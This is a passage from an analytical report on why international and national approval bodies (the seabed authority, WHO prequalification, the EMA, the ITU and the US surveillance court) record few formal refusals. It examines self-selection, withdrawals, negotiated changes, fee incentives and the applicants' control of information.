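A body can also have a low refusal rate because its standard requires little beyond what applicants would do anyway. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued similarly that governments choose which treaties to sign, and mostly choose undemanding ones. They were responding to scholars who had found that governments mostly keep their treaty commitments with hardly any enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement was unimportant.

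They compared this to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost three-quarters of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces. They called a treaty's equivalent of musical difficulty its depth, meaning how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. They also cited research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals mostly recorded reductions that polluters were already prepared to make.

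Chayes and Chayes (1993) had set out the opposing view three years earlier in *On Compliance*. They agreed that governments need not join treaties that go against their interests, but argued that those interests can change. Preparing for a negotiation forces departments to argue with one another, and governments sometimes discover what they want in the process. Governments often break treaties for reasons other than a calculation that cheating pays. Chayes and Chayes accepted that good compliance can go with a bad result. The members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high.

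Both arguments apply to approval bodies. The ISA's test for extending a contract looks shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, since contractors can meet it by citing the lack of rules on commercial mining. But a demanding standard can also lead weak candidates to improve. If 20 of the 40 unsound candidates in the example fixed their problems to qualify, the strict body would receive 80 applications and refuse 4, so its refusal rate would still be 5 per cent.

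Some manufacturers may have upgraded their factories to get their medicines prequalified by WHO. An external assessment for WHO (2019) put the donor-funded market open to prequalified products at about $3.5 billion, a large reward for meeting the standard. The number of manufacturers with at least one prequalified medicine rose from 9 in 2003 to 72 in 2018, and for vaccines from 15 to 40. But WHO was also adding diseases and products to the programme, so the growth alone does not show that any manufacturer improved.

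### Sponsorship at the seabed authority

A state that sponsors a seabed mining company is responsible for it, so the state has a reason to turn away companies that might cause damage or run out of money. If governments screened carefully, the ISA would see only sound applicants, and its lack of known refusals would be unsurprising.

A seabed mining company needs only one government to sponsor it. Suppose ten governments are open to sponsoring such companies, and each would turn down a particular weak company with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, the company has a 65 per cent chance of finding a sponsor. A government that hopes for income from mining also has a reason to overlook problems, and when a state enterprise applies, the government is vouching for its own company.

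Governments sponsored both Marawa, which still lacked a partner years into its contract, and Impossible Metals Bahrain, whose ownership and funding were unsettled. These are only two cases, but they suggest that sponsorship is a weak filter and that careful selection by governments does not explain the ISA's approvals.

### WHO's invitations and prior approvals

WHO has more control over who can apply to its prequalification programme. Its invitations for medicines describe a product by its active ingredient and dose, and any manufacturer of that product may respond, as Rethink Priorities explains. The invitations select for what health programmes need but don't separate good manufacturers from bad ones. WHO's *24th Invitation to Manufacturers of Antimalarial Medicines* (2026), for example, added one more strength of a dispersible malaria tablet, so companies already making that tablet became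 eligible without changing it.

The rules for vaccines do more to screen for quality. WHO accepts an application only if the vaccine is on its priority list, has the features that immunisation programmes require, and already has marketing authorisation from a national regulator. The regulator in the country of manufacture must also have reached a certain "maturity level". In a draft of its revised procedure, WHO (2026) sets this at level 3 and says it will not process an application until it has finished assessing the regulator. According to WHO's *Regulatory Agencies*, qualifying regulators inspect vaccine factories, evaluate clinical performance and operate a system for releasing each lot of vaccine.

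When a body requires prior approval from another regulator, that regulator refuses many of the candidates the body would otherwise have refused itself. Suppose the 100 candidates in the example can't judge their own quality and all apply to a national regulator as strict as the strict body. The regulator approves 57 sound candidates and 4 unsound ones. If WHO then applies an equally strict test and judges independently, it refuses about 6 of the 61, or 11 per cent. Without the national regulator, it would have refused 39 of 100. WHO's refusal rate is lower even though its standard is the same and no candidate has chosen not to apply.

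Unlike WHO's vaccines programme, its medicines programme does not require a mature regulator in the producing country. Rethink Priorities attributes the difference to the complexity and variability of vaccines and the lower risk of generic medicines. If WHO published its rejections, comparing the two programmes could show how much the requirement reduces them.

Eligibility rules also keep out some sound candidates. In February 2026, the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI), a health charity, interviewed African vaccine manufacturers, who named national approvals that take up to three years and the certification of their national regulators among the main obstacles (CHAI, *African Vaccine Manufacturing 2026 Supply Landscape*, 2026). A manufacturer facing these obstacles may be unable to apply even if its vaccine is good.

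Other candidates may misjudge their chances. *Navigating complexity to improve global access*, from the Global Health Technologies Coalition, found that outsiders poorly understand how WHO's treatment guidelines connect with prequalification. This confusion weakens self-selection, because some good candidates will stay away and some poor ones will file. WHO tries to reduce it by offering to meet manufacturers while a vaccine is still in development. For vaccines, the evidence favours selection before filing over automatic approval as the explanation for rare refusals, but much of that selection comes from WHO's own entry rules and the decisions of national regulators.

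### Tests that separate deterrence from automatic approval

One test for self-selection is to compare applications and refusals before and after a body tightens its standard. In the example, a body that moves from approving everyone to the lax standard still receives 100 applications, but its refusals rise from 0 to 19. If it then moves to the strict standard, applications fall to 60 and refusals to 3. The fall in refusals alone would look like growing leniency, when in fact 40 applicants have stopped applying. The counts should cover several years, since candidates may rush to file before a stricter rule takes effect.

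If neither number changes, the body may be ignoring its new rule, or its old rule may already have deterred the unsound candidates. Loosening the standard would show which explanation is right. If the strict body raised an unsound candidate's chance of approval from 10 to 30 per cent, all 40 would apply and refusals would rise from 3 to 31. A looser standard would change nothing at a body that approves everyone.

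Downs and colleagues applied a version of this test to areas of treaty-making where the rules had become more demanding. Under the GATT, governments had authorised trade retaliation only once, and either party to a dispute could block a ruling. When governments agreed to deeper commitments and created the WTO, they also made rulings and retaliation close to automatic. European governments similarly strengthened their common court as they integrated further. This supports the view that the earlier good record depended partly on easy commitments. But two cases leave plenty of room for doubt, and governments could have had other reasons for strengthening enforcement.

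The ISA may provide a cleaner test once it has rules for commercial mining. Its 21 contractors will then have to decide whether to apply under a new standard. If many hold back while the ISA approves those that apply, that would be some evidence of deterrence, unless metal prices have made mining unattractive.

The other test is to audit the applicants that the body approved. An audit of the strict body's 57 approvals would find no unsound candidates, while 40 per cent of the approvals at the body that ignores quality would be unsound, even though the two bodies have the same refusal rate. If the audit always recognises an unsound candidate, a random sample of just ten approvals would find at least one more than 99 per cent of the time at the body that ignores quality, and about 98 per cent of the time at the lax body.

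Evidence that a medicine was approved by mistake often emerges without a formal audit. Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. Carpenter and Ting treated such cases as mistaken approvals and looked for patterns across FDA decisions. They found that, under particular conditions, these errors were less common among drugs from larger firms. Checks after approval can therefore show what kinds of applicants are approved by mistake, as well as how many.

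WHO's draft vaccine procedure would produce similar evidence. At least once a year, laboratories working for WHO would test samples from three to five batches of vaccines supplied to UN agencies, and inspectors would typically return to each factory every three years. A factory can deteriorate after WHO lists its vaccine, so a failure in the first year is stronger evidence that the original decision was wrong than a failure in the tenth. The nearest equivalent at the ISA is the Commission's review of annual reports, which the contractors write themselves.

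## How applications are corrected or withdrawn before a formal decision

An applicant that has misjudged its chances usually finds out before the decision. It learns from the reviewers' questions what they object to, and can then correct the problem, ask for less or withdraw. None of these outcomes counts as a formal refusal, even if the applicant acted only because a refusal was likely.

### Corrections at the seabed, satellite and health bodies

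The Legal and Technical Commission of the International Seabed Authority (ISA) can ask for corrections even after it has decided to recommend approval. It only sent questions to India and Impossible Metals Bahrain during its review, but it went further with Nauru Ocean Resources, whose disputed contract was about to expire. The ISA's *Application for extension of the contract for exploration for polymetallic nodules* (2026) records that the Commission asked the company for more data and then, on 10 July, recommended a five-year extension. It also asked the Secretary-General to ensure that the company's work programme took account of the Commission's questions and discussions before the programme became part of the new agreement.

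The Council could therefore approve the extension before the work programme was final. The Commission has little reason to recommend refusing a flawed plan if it can have the plan fixed after approval. The published recommendation doesn't include the questions or the changes, so readers can't tell whether the company had to, for example, promise more environmental research or only correct a timetable.

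The first corrections at the ITU are mostly clerical. Filings that fail at this stage usually do so because the government has not answered the Radiocommunication Bureau's questions within 30 days. An ITU official, Chuen Chern Loo, told satellite operators that too many filings lacked basic information and urged them to "do your homework", as de Selding reported in *ITU says satellite fillings now processed in 2 months or less*. The ITU secretariat estimated that advance information that fails at this stage still costs 70 to 80 per cent as much to process as advance information that passes, while for other filings the figure is closer to 40 per cent.

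Governments have more to correct when the Bureau examines a notice and returns it. Resubmitted notices now generally contain so much new information that the Bureau has to examine them again, which takes more work than the ITU expected when it set its fees in 2005. In other cases, the government asks the Bureau to record the frequencies for information, which needs little processing.

WHO times its own work and the manufacturer's separately, so the days a manufacturer spends answering questions do not count towards WHO's time. For a full assessment of a medicine, WHO's *Report on the performance of PQT on key performance indicators* (2024) gives the manufacturer 450 days in addition to WHO's 270. The manufacturer's limit is not strict, since about a third of the medicines that WHO listed in 2023 after a full assessment had exceeded it, and WHO set no target for how many should meet it. These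 figures cover only listed products, so they would leave out any case in which a manufacturer stopped answering and WHO closed its file.

WHO also carried out 157 inspections in 2023, 117 on site and 40 from documents. When inspectors find faults, the site proposes corrections, which may involve changing how the factory works, a far bigger task than supplying a missing form. WHO then reviews the proposed corrections, and it completed 74 per cent of these reviews within 30 days.

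In the 2019 external assessment for WHO, manufacturers that had asked WHO for advice early in development said they were satisfied with the help, but many others did not know that WHO offered it.

### Advice and questions at the European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which reviews medicines for the European Union, publishes much more about applications that fail. Its human medicines committee issues a positive or negative opinion, and the European Commission then makes the binding decision. A negative opinion is therefore the agency's equivalent of a formal refusal.

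Many companies consult EMA before they apply. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* reports 647 requests for scientific advice that year, compared with 105 applications for approval. *The Added Value of Patient Engagement in Early Dialogue at EMA* explains that the advice is voluntary and does not bind the company. *Improving Interactions Between Health Technology Assessment Bodies and Regulatory Agencies* cites an analysis by Hofer and colleagues of applications from 2008 to 2012. The EU authorised 85 per cent of those that had received and followed early advice, and 41 per cent of those that had not. The advice probably explains only part of the gap, because a company that can afford the trials EMA recommends may also have a better medicine or more experienced staff.

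Once a company has applied, the committee has up to 210 days to assess the medicine, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. The committee sends its first list of questions at Day 120. The company has three months to reply and can ask for up to three more. By Day 180 the committee has assessed the answers and sends a list of outstanding issues. The company has one month to respond to these and can ask for one more. EMA does not let companies include substantial data from new studies in their replies unless the committee has asked for them. A company can therefore explain or reanalyse a weak trial during the review, but it usually can't replace it with a new one.

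Companies used to get extra time fairly easily, and 42 per cent of applicants asked for it in 2023. In July 2024, EMA began applying its rules more strictly and stopped granting long extensions to applicants that had filed immature dossiers. The trade publication Pink Sheet found, in *EMA's Tougher Stance On Substandard Filings Shows Early Success*, that no company had withdrawn because the agency denied it more time. The companies answered by the deadline, so at least some of them had not needed the extension.

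### Withdrawals before a negative opinion

In 2025 the EMA's committee gave 104 positive opinions and 7 negative ones, and companies withdrew 20 applications before it reached an opinion. EMA's *Human medicines in 2025* (2026) puts the withdrawals at 22, perhaps because it also counts some that came after an opinion. The formal refusal rate was 7 in 111, or 6.3 per cent, but 27 of 131 applications, or 21 per cent, were withdrawn or received a negative opinion. The committee later re-examined one of the seven refused medicines, Rezurock, which treats a complication of transplants, and gave it a positive opinion in January 2026.

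The overall rate also depends on what kinds of medicines companies submit. Of the 104 positive opinions, 51 were for generics or biosimilars, which are copies of medicines already on the market. None of the seven negative opinions was for a copy. The formal refusal rate for all other medicines was therefore 7 in 60, or about 12 per cent.

Withdrawals outnumbered refusals in earlier periods too. *Main Reasons for Registration Application Refusal*, a study of Brazil's drug regulator, cites Pignatti and colleagues' count of EMA applications from 1997 to 2000. *Licensing failure in the European decentralised procedure* (2015) covers a separate European route in which one national regulator, in this case the Netherlands', leads the review for several countries. The non-approval shares in the table exclude applications still under review.

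| Procedure and period | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Formal refusal rate | Non-approval share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA, September 1997 to April 2000 | 79 | 3 | 29 | 3.7% | 29% |
| Decentralised procedure led by the Netherlands, 2008–2012 | 444 | 8 | 40 | 1.8% | 9.8% |
| EMA, 2025 | 104 | 7 | 20 | 6.3% | 21% |

By contrast, Brazil's regulator refused half the applications for generic and similar medicines during the study period. The applications may have been worse, or the regulator may have given companies fewer chances to correct or withdraw them.

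A withdrawal is evidence of a hidden refusal only if the application would otherwise have been refused. *Critical analysis of withdrawn drug applications in marketing authorization procedures* (Hitsch and Seifert, 2026) covers all 330 withdrawals that the EMA published between 2006 and 2024, about a quarter of which concerned changes to medicines already on the market. In 288 cases (87 per cent), the committee was not recommending approval when the company withdrew. In 25 cases, the company withdrew before the review was far enough along for the committee to take a view, and in 16 it withdrew despite a positive opinion, mostly for strategic or economic reasons.

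In their own letters, companies gave the agency's evaluation as their reason in 237 of the 330 cases and cited their marketing strategy in 49. Bristol-Myers Squibb, for example, withdrew an application to use two of its cancer drugs together as a first treatment for lung cancer. According to the NHS's *Application seeking use of nivolumab and ipilimumab in the first-line treatment*, the committee could not conclude from the supporting study that the benefits outweighed the risks.

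If 87 per cent of the 20 applications withdrawn in 2025 were also heading for a negative opinion, there would have been about 17 more refusals without the withdrawals. The formal refusal rate would have been about 19 per cent, three times the published figure. This is only an estimate, since some of those companies might have persuaded the committee if they had continued.

Most companies that withdraw do so late. Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers (2026), in *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, studied 47 applications that failed between 2021 and 2025, leaving out copies of existing medicines. Companies had withdrawn 31 of them, and the committee had refused 16. The withdrawals came at these points:

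| Point of withdrawal | Applications |
|---|---|
| Before the first list of questions | 1 |
| After the first list, without answering | 9 |
| After answering the first list | 1 |
| After the list of outstanding issues, without answering | 10 |
| After answering the outstanding issues | 10 |

The ten companies that withdrew just before the opinion had spent an average of 536 days under review, slightly longer than the 523 days for applications that the committee refused. The only company to withdraw before the first questions did so for commercial reasons after a takeover.

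Some companies withdraw to fix a problem and apply again. Nearly half of the withdrawn applications had serious manufacturing problems, compared with a quarter of the refused ones. Pennings and colleagues, who work for a regulatory consultancy, explained that new factory work or another inspection often takes longer than the pauses the agency allows. They also suggested that refused applicants had had more time to fix their manufacturing problems because they had gone through every round of questions.

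In other cases the company could have had approval, but not on the terms it wanted. Of the nine companies that withdrew without answering the first list, five had sought approval for a wider group of patients than their evidence supported. Narrowing the group can solve the problem, but it also shrinks the market. For these companies, a narrower approval may have been worth less than the cost of continuing the application.

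The EMA's formal refusal rate is low mostly because companies withdraw applications before the agency can refuse them, and there is little sign that it approves applications automatically.

### The US surveillance court's defence

The best-known argument over a near-total approval rate concerns a national body, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges decide whether the government may carry out surveillance and searches for foreign intelligence. In 2013 critics cited its approval rate of more than 99 per cent as evidence that the court was a rubber stamp. Walton (2013), then its presiding judge, replied in letters to Congress that the rate covered only final applications and did not include anything that happened before that stage.

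The government normally sends the court a near-final draft at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff reviews the draft, often telephones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge. The judge then reaches a preliminary view, which the staff lawyer passes on to the government. The government can then add facts, reduce its request, ask for a hearing, file the application unchanged or drop it. It therefore usually knows what the judge is likely to do before it files a final version.

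The court had just begun to count these changes. From July to September 2013, its questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of matters. The count left out corrections of typing errors but included changes to the information the government supplied and to the powers the court granted. Walton acknowledged that it could be a "judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

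He also pointed out that judges approved ordinary criminal wiretaps even more often, failing to authorise only 5 of 13,593 applications from 2008 to 2012. The comparison does little to settle the argument because those courts use a similar system of drafts, so their approval rate could also result from bargaining over drafts or from light scrutiny.

A law passed in 2015 requires the courts to publish better figures. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts now counts an application as denied if the government drops it after learning that the court would not grant it as proposed. It counts an order as modified if, for instance, the court shortens the surveillance, changes the description of the target or adds a reporting requirement. Adding facts does not by itself count as a modification. If the court approves some targets or methods but not others, the office counts the order as partly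 denied.

The two ways of counting gave very different results for 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) counted 250 final applications that involved electronic surveillance. The court approved all of them, eight (about 3 per cent) with modifications. The courts themselves counted 257 applications, starting from the drafts and including physical searches. The court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied 3 in full, so it changed or denied 39 per cent.

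These figures support Walton's claim that the court often changes what the government asks for. They give less support to his suggestion that the government often drops applications after a warning. Such cases are counted as full denials, and there were none in 2024 and at most three in 2025. The government may have dropped applications more often in 2013, before anyone published comparable figures. In recent years, the court's low refusal rate has mostly reflected changes to applications, whereas the EMA's reflects withdrawals.

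### When a negotiated change amounts to a refusal

Walton's argument can apply to any approval body. If reviewers block the objectionable part of every proposal before the final vote, the body can refuse a lot and still have a record of unanimous approvals. But an approval with changes still lets the applicant go ahead, so it is a partial refusal only if the applicant lost something it wanted and would not otherwise have given up.

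A decision clearly meets this test when the court removes one of two targets from an application, because the government then can't monitor that person under the order. A new reporting requirement is a weaker case, because the surveillance can go ahead as planned. The published totals for modified orders don't separate these two kinds of change. The share of 2025 applications that the court refused at least in part could therefore be as low as 7 per cent, counting only full and partial denials, or as high as 39 per cent, counting every modification too.

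James Boasberg, a later presiding judge, said in March 2026 that the court required changes to about 20 per cent of applications before approving them (Swift, 2026, *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*). He gave the example that judges might ask how the government knows that a suspect, rather than his wife, will use a particular computer. That question could protect an innocent person if the government has no good answer, but the surveillance stays the same if the government already has the evidence and only needs to add a paragraph.

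Outsiders can't tell which happens more often, because the applications are secret. Soon after Walton's letter, the law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO that the data were "practically useless" without a better idea of what the court was objecting to. He doubted that its objections were as forceful as people might like.

The court's staff met government lawyers as often as two or three times a week, which Texas Public Radio (2013) thought could make the court look too close to the government. These meetings may help the court find weaknesses in an application, but they may also teach the government how to word the next one so that it passes, without making it any more justified. If the government expects the court to trim its requests, it can also ask for more than it needs. The number of modifications would then rise while the government still got what it wanted.

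Withdrawals at the EMA are much stronger evidence of refusal without a formal decision. The company gets no approval, and the agency usually publishes the company's letter explaining the withdrawal and an assessment report with the committee's objections. Hitsch and Seifert could therefore check the committee's position in each case. Outsiders can also use the reports to check whether the agency invented objections to look strict.

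At the ITU, supplying missing data is only paperwork and should not count as avoiding a refusal. There is a better case for counting a resubmitted notice if the government had to change its satellite's frequencies or power to protect another country's network. But the ITU's totals do not separate these resubmissions from those that only added documents.

WHO's factory inspections probably lead to some of the most substantial changes that any of these bodies require. A manufacturer that has to rebuild a production line before WHO lists its medicine has, in effect, had its first application refused. To show how common this is, WHO would need to publish how many applicants had to make corrections before being listed and how many never completed them.

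The claim is hardest to assess at the International Seabed Authority (ISA). The Commission's questions could lead contractors to monitor more of the seabed or drop risky equipment tests, which would be real concessions. But the Commission did not publish the changes it wanted from Nauru Ocean Resources, so they can't count as evidence of strictness. Publishing the company's original work programme alongside the version in the signed agreement would show how much of it the Commission had changed.

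## How dependence on fees and on applicants affects decisions

Extending Nauru Ocean Resources' contract by five years will also bring the ISA about $500,000, because every contractor owes $100,000 a year from January 2027. Income that starts only after approval gives a body a direct reason to approve, unlike a fee that an applicant owes whatever the outcome. Approval bodies also depend on applicants for information, which can make a bad application hard to recognise.

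### Fees for processing applications

The International Seabed Authority (ISA) cannot profit from its application fee. Under its nodule regulations, it refunds any part of the $500,000 fee that it does not spend on processing the application. If processing costs more than the fee, the applicant pays the difference, up to a further $50,000. The refund deadline is counted from the signing of the contract, so the rules set no date for repaying an applicant that never gets a contract, apparently because the drafters gave little thought to refusals.

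Application fees have not always covered the cost of processing. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) received $1.05 million in fees for four applications it considered in 2011, but the provisional cost of processing them was about $1.48 million (*Status of fees paid for processing of applications*, 2012). Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining had each paid $250,000, but their applications cost $447,690 and $425,710 to process because the ISA considered them over several years. Deferring these applications therefore added to the ISA's costs without bringing in more fees. The current fee would have covered the cost of each of the four applications.

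One of the four applicants, the China Ocean Mineral Resources Research and Development Association, used a different payment option. The rules for sulphides allowed it to pay $50,000 at the start and then an annual fee, for a total of up to $800,000 over a 15-year contract. Up to $750,000 of that depended on approval. In 2014 the Council provisionally adopted an amendment that replaced this option with a fixed fee of $500,000 and the same refund rule as for nodules. The International Seabed Authority (2014) put the amendment to the Assembly, in which all members sit.

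The ITU charges governments for examining satellite filings, and an unfavourable finding does not cancel the charge. The ITU has not charged for filings that are not receivable, so it has a slight financial reason to accept them, but there are probably too few of them to matter.

The ITU charges fees but still faces a shortage of money. The ITU's *Summary of Decisions of the 100th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2025) records that the Bureau was still taking more than the allowed four months to process coordination requests. The Board feared that the ITU's budget would leave too few resources for this work.

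Even a fee that does not depend on the outcome can reward leniency if applicants can apply elsewhere. A body that becomes known for refusing applications may receive fewer the next year, and so collect less in fees. The ISA's refund rule removes most of this incentive, because the ISA would also avoid the cost of processing the applications it lost.

### Income that starts after approval

The International Seabed Authority (ISA) charges an annual fee on each contract to pay for administering and supervising it. The ISA raised the fee from $60,000 to $80,000 in January 2022 (International Seabed Authority, 2021) and has approved a further rise to $100,000, which has yet to take effect (International Seabed Authority, 2025). At $80,000 each, the 31 contracts bring in about $2.5 million a year, or 19 per cent of the ISA's budget.

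The table draws on the International Seabed Authority's *Status of overhead charges for the administration and supervision of contracts* (2025). The last row combines its 2025 cost estimate with the current number of contracts and the revised budget for 2027–2028.

| Year | Contracts | Estimated yearly cost per contract | Yearly charge per contract | Share of ISA budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 11 | $52,182 | $47,000 | 7% |
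| 2017 | 27 | $63,908 | $60,000 | 18% |
| 2021 | 29 | $80,308 | $80,000 | 25% |
| 2027 | 31 | $102,994 | $100,000 | 20% |

In every row the charge is slightly below the estimated average cost of a contract, but that average includes $660,000 for Council and Commission meetings, most of which would take place anyway. If one more contract added only half the average cost, the ISA would gain about $730,000 from it over 15 years.

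The charge also pays for jobs. The ISA attributes 90 per cent of its compliance unit's work to servicing contracts. The unit had four full-time staff in 2025, and the ISA planned to add a fifth in 2026. The unit's staff therefore have some interest in contracts continuing, but they do not decide applications.

Commercial mining could bring the ISA far more money. The ISA has received no royalties, and governments are still negotiating how much miners should pay. *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026) reports that at the July 2026 session the campaign group Oceans North cited a model in which seabed mining costs mines on land $1.9 billion in a peak year. Oceans North said this far exceeded what the ISA might earn that year. The figure is only a rough upper limit on the ISA's earnings, but even 1 per cent of it, $19 million,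 would exceed the ISA's annual budget.

Mining would benefit the member governments of the International Seabed Authority (ISA), which pay its administrative costs only until it has enough income from other sources and would share in any surplus. The secretariat's plans for growth also depend on mining. For 2027–2028, the Secretary-General asked for $37.9 million, up from $26.4 million for the previous two years, largely to prepare for a move from exploration to mining. In the proposal, the ISA (2026) argued that "institutional readiness must precede revenue flows".

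So far there is little sign that the prospect of royalties determines how governments act. Forty-six countries now support a moratorium or precautionary pause on seabed mining, although all of them could share in the income. Countries with mines on land might lose more from seabed mining than they gained. There will be better evidence when the ISA considers its first application for commercial mining.

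WHO's prequalification programme depends on fees and donors. GHTC, the health technologies coalition, found in its 2022 review that fee income had fallen during the pandemic, partly because of lower sales. This suggests that some of WHO's fees vary with sales of products it has already listed, and that each new listing could therefore bring in more income. The programme also managed many small grants, which added to its administrative work. GHTC could not determine the size of the programme's budget shortfall because WHO had not yet published its actual revenues for 2021 and 2022.

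### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence that payment affects judgement comes from a trial involving factories in Gujarat, India. The state required certain polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor that reported high emissions risked losing a client.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system, which allocated auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

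Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Emissions from the plants they audited then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system, or about a fifth of the usual spread between plants.

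The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from pooled payment and how much from random assignment, repeat measurements or bonuses. It also concerned auditors who measured emissions, not officials who approved projects. An engineer can check an emissions reading by measuring the same chimney again, but there is no equally simple way to check whether a seabed plan offers "effective protection" of an ecosystem.

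The ISA already has something like the central pool. Contractors pay a standard charge into its budget and cannot choose which members of the Commission review their work. But governments nominate those members, and some governments are contractors themselves. In July 2026 the Council filled a vacancy left by a South Korean member with another South Korean nominee, although South Korea holds an exploration contract. Members are supposed to act in a personal capacity, but a member who wants to be nominated again may be reluctant to oppose their own government's project.

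A seabed mining company also chooses its sponsoring state, much as the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors. Similarly, under the European decentralised procedure for medicines, the company picks the national regulator that leads the review and pays it a fee.

The trial therefore gives good reason to worry wherever applicants choose who vouches for them, but the 80 per cent figure cannot be assumed to apply to an intergovernmental body.

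### Fee-funded regulators that refuse

A regulator that depends on fees can still refuse applicants without losing their business if they have little choice but to keep applying. The European Medicines Agency gets most of its income from companies, including annual fees for medicines already on the market. Yet about one in five applications failed in 2025, counting withdrawals. Companies keep applying because they can't sell a new medicine across the EU without the agency's approval.

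WHO's experience with COVID-19 tests also suggests that fees matter less than the quality of applications. Manufacturers submitted nearly 200 dossiers for emergency listing, according to GHTC's review. By June 2022 WHO had assessed 95 of them and listed 30 tests, about a third of those assessed. WHO charged no assessment fees for products used in public health emergencies, and it later listed most of the mpox tests it received under the same emergency procedure. The lower share for COVID-19 tests probably has more to do with who applied than with the lack of fees, since the pandemic drew in a rush of new manufacturers.

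### Dependence on the governments that pay

Replacing applicants' fees with public money makes a body more dependent on governments. Under the revised budget, the ISA's members would contribute about $12 million a year. A member charged the maximum rate of 22 per cent would pay about $2.7 million, nearly as much as all 31 contracts together bring in.

Many members of the International Seabed Authority (ISA) pay late or not at all. According to its *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026), 49 members had been in arrears for two years or more, and six of them had never paid anything. Most of these debts are small. Unpaid contributions for 1998 to 2025 totalled $572,698, while the ISA had already received $7.3 million for 2026 by mid-June. The ISA could manage without payments from most of the members in arrears, but not without those from its largest contributors.

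The governments that fund the International Seabed Authority have kept its budget down. The Finance Committee asked the Secretary-General to revise the $37.9 million proposal, and the Authority cut it to $30.7 million (International Seabed Authority, 2026). About $0.9 million of the cut was for a new economic commission, which the committee wanted governments to consider separately. France still thought the remaining 16 per cent increase was excessive, and Russia preferred no increase. Japan found it hard to approve spending on preparations for mining that had no clear start date.

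Although none of this amounts to pressure to approve applications, tight budgets can make approval more likely by leaving reviewers with less time and fewer ways to check what applicants tell them. At the same July session, the Commission asked for more administrative and technical support to cope with its growing workload. WHO's programme was also short of permanent staff in 2022 and relied heavily on outside consultants, partly because of staffing policies set by member governments.

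Public money doesn't fully separate the ISA from its applicants either. Two of the three contracts that the Council extended in July belonged to a German government institute and the Chinese association. Germany and China also help fund the ISA, so they could object to a refusal both as applicants and as contributors.

### Information that only the applicant holds

The ISA's contractors collect much of the evidence used to judge them. Each contract requires the contractor to record environmental conditions before mining begins, monitor the effects of its work and report the results every year. In July 2026 the Commission's chair said that many contractors needed to explain better how their studies would support future environmental assessments. The Deep-Ocean Stewardship Initiative, a network of deep-sea experts, warned that contractors put different amounts of effort into sampling, which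 could leave considerable gaps in the data.

Outsiders can see only part of this evidence. Under the nodule regulations, a contractor decides, in consultation with the Secretary-General, which of its data are confidential. Only authorised secretariat staff and Commission members may then use them. The 36 governments on the Council therefore vote without seeing the confidential data and have to rely on the Commission's account.

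The ISA first reviews the confidentiality of data ten years after receiving them or when the contract expires, whichever is later. Under a 15-year contract with one five-year extension, data filed in the first year stay confidential for about 20 years. Even then, they remain confidential if the contractor shows that release would carry a substantial risk of serious and unfair economic harm.

Information that the International Seabed Authority needs to write rules on safety or on protecting the marine environment does not count as confidential, unless it concerns the design of a company's own equipment. Outside scientists should therefore be able to examine much of the environmental data, but they have less chance of checking a contractor's resource estimates, finances or mining technology.

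Other outside checks are also limited. The Finance Committee noted in July that voluntary funding for civil society groups to report on the ISA's meetings had fallen. But that month the Council welcomed the Commission's decision to name contractors whose performance needed attention, and asked for the naming to continue every year. Outsiders can now identify these contractors, but they still can't see the data behind the concerns.

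WHO can check applicants' claims more easily than the ISA can, because it can inspect a factory and send a product to a laboratory. To check a seabed survey independently, the ISA would have to send a ship to a remote part of the ocean. Its dependence on contractors' data therefore explains its approvals more convincingly than the income it receives from contractors. This supports the view that weak applications can pass because reviewers have few ways to expose them.

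A body can also make missing information count against the applicant. The ITU's Bureau asked Mexico for evidence that two satellite networks, SOLIDARIDAD 2M and SOLIDARIDAD 2MA, were still operating, and received no answer even after two reminders. In November 2025 the Radio Regulations Board told the Bureau to cancel the networks' entries in the register. Some ISA contractors have failed to answer the Commission or have answered inadequately, but so far this has mainly led to further questions and publicity. The ISA could not copy the ITU's rule exactly, because it is much harder to determine whether a contractor has done enough research than whether a satellite is operating. But it could set a date after which an unanswered question counts as a failure to meet the contract.

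### Ways to reduce dependence

The remedies tested in Gujarat would need some changes to work at the ISA. The ISA could have a small random panel of the Commission's 41 members examine each application first, excluding anyone nominated by the applicant's government or its sponsoring state. If all 41 members were eligible and an applicant had won over four of them, a random panel of five would include none of the four about 58 per cent of the time, and a majority of the panel would come from the four less than 1 per cent of the time. The need for specialist knowledge would limit how random the choice could be, because five lawyers could not judge a biological survey.

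The ISA already pools contractors' payments, so repeat measurements might help more. Checking one contract in five would mean about six expeditions or equipment inspections a year. The revised budget for contract management includes $186,500 for travel and $297,000 for consultants over two years, which would pay for little work at sea. Contractors could fund the checks through a higher annual charge, as long as the ISA chose the scientists.

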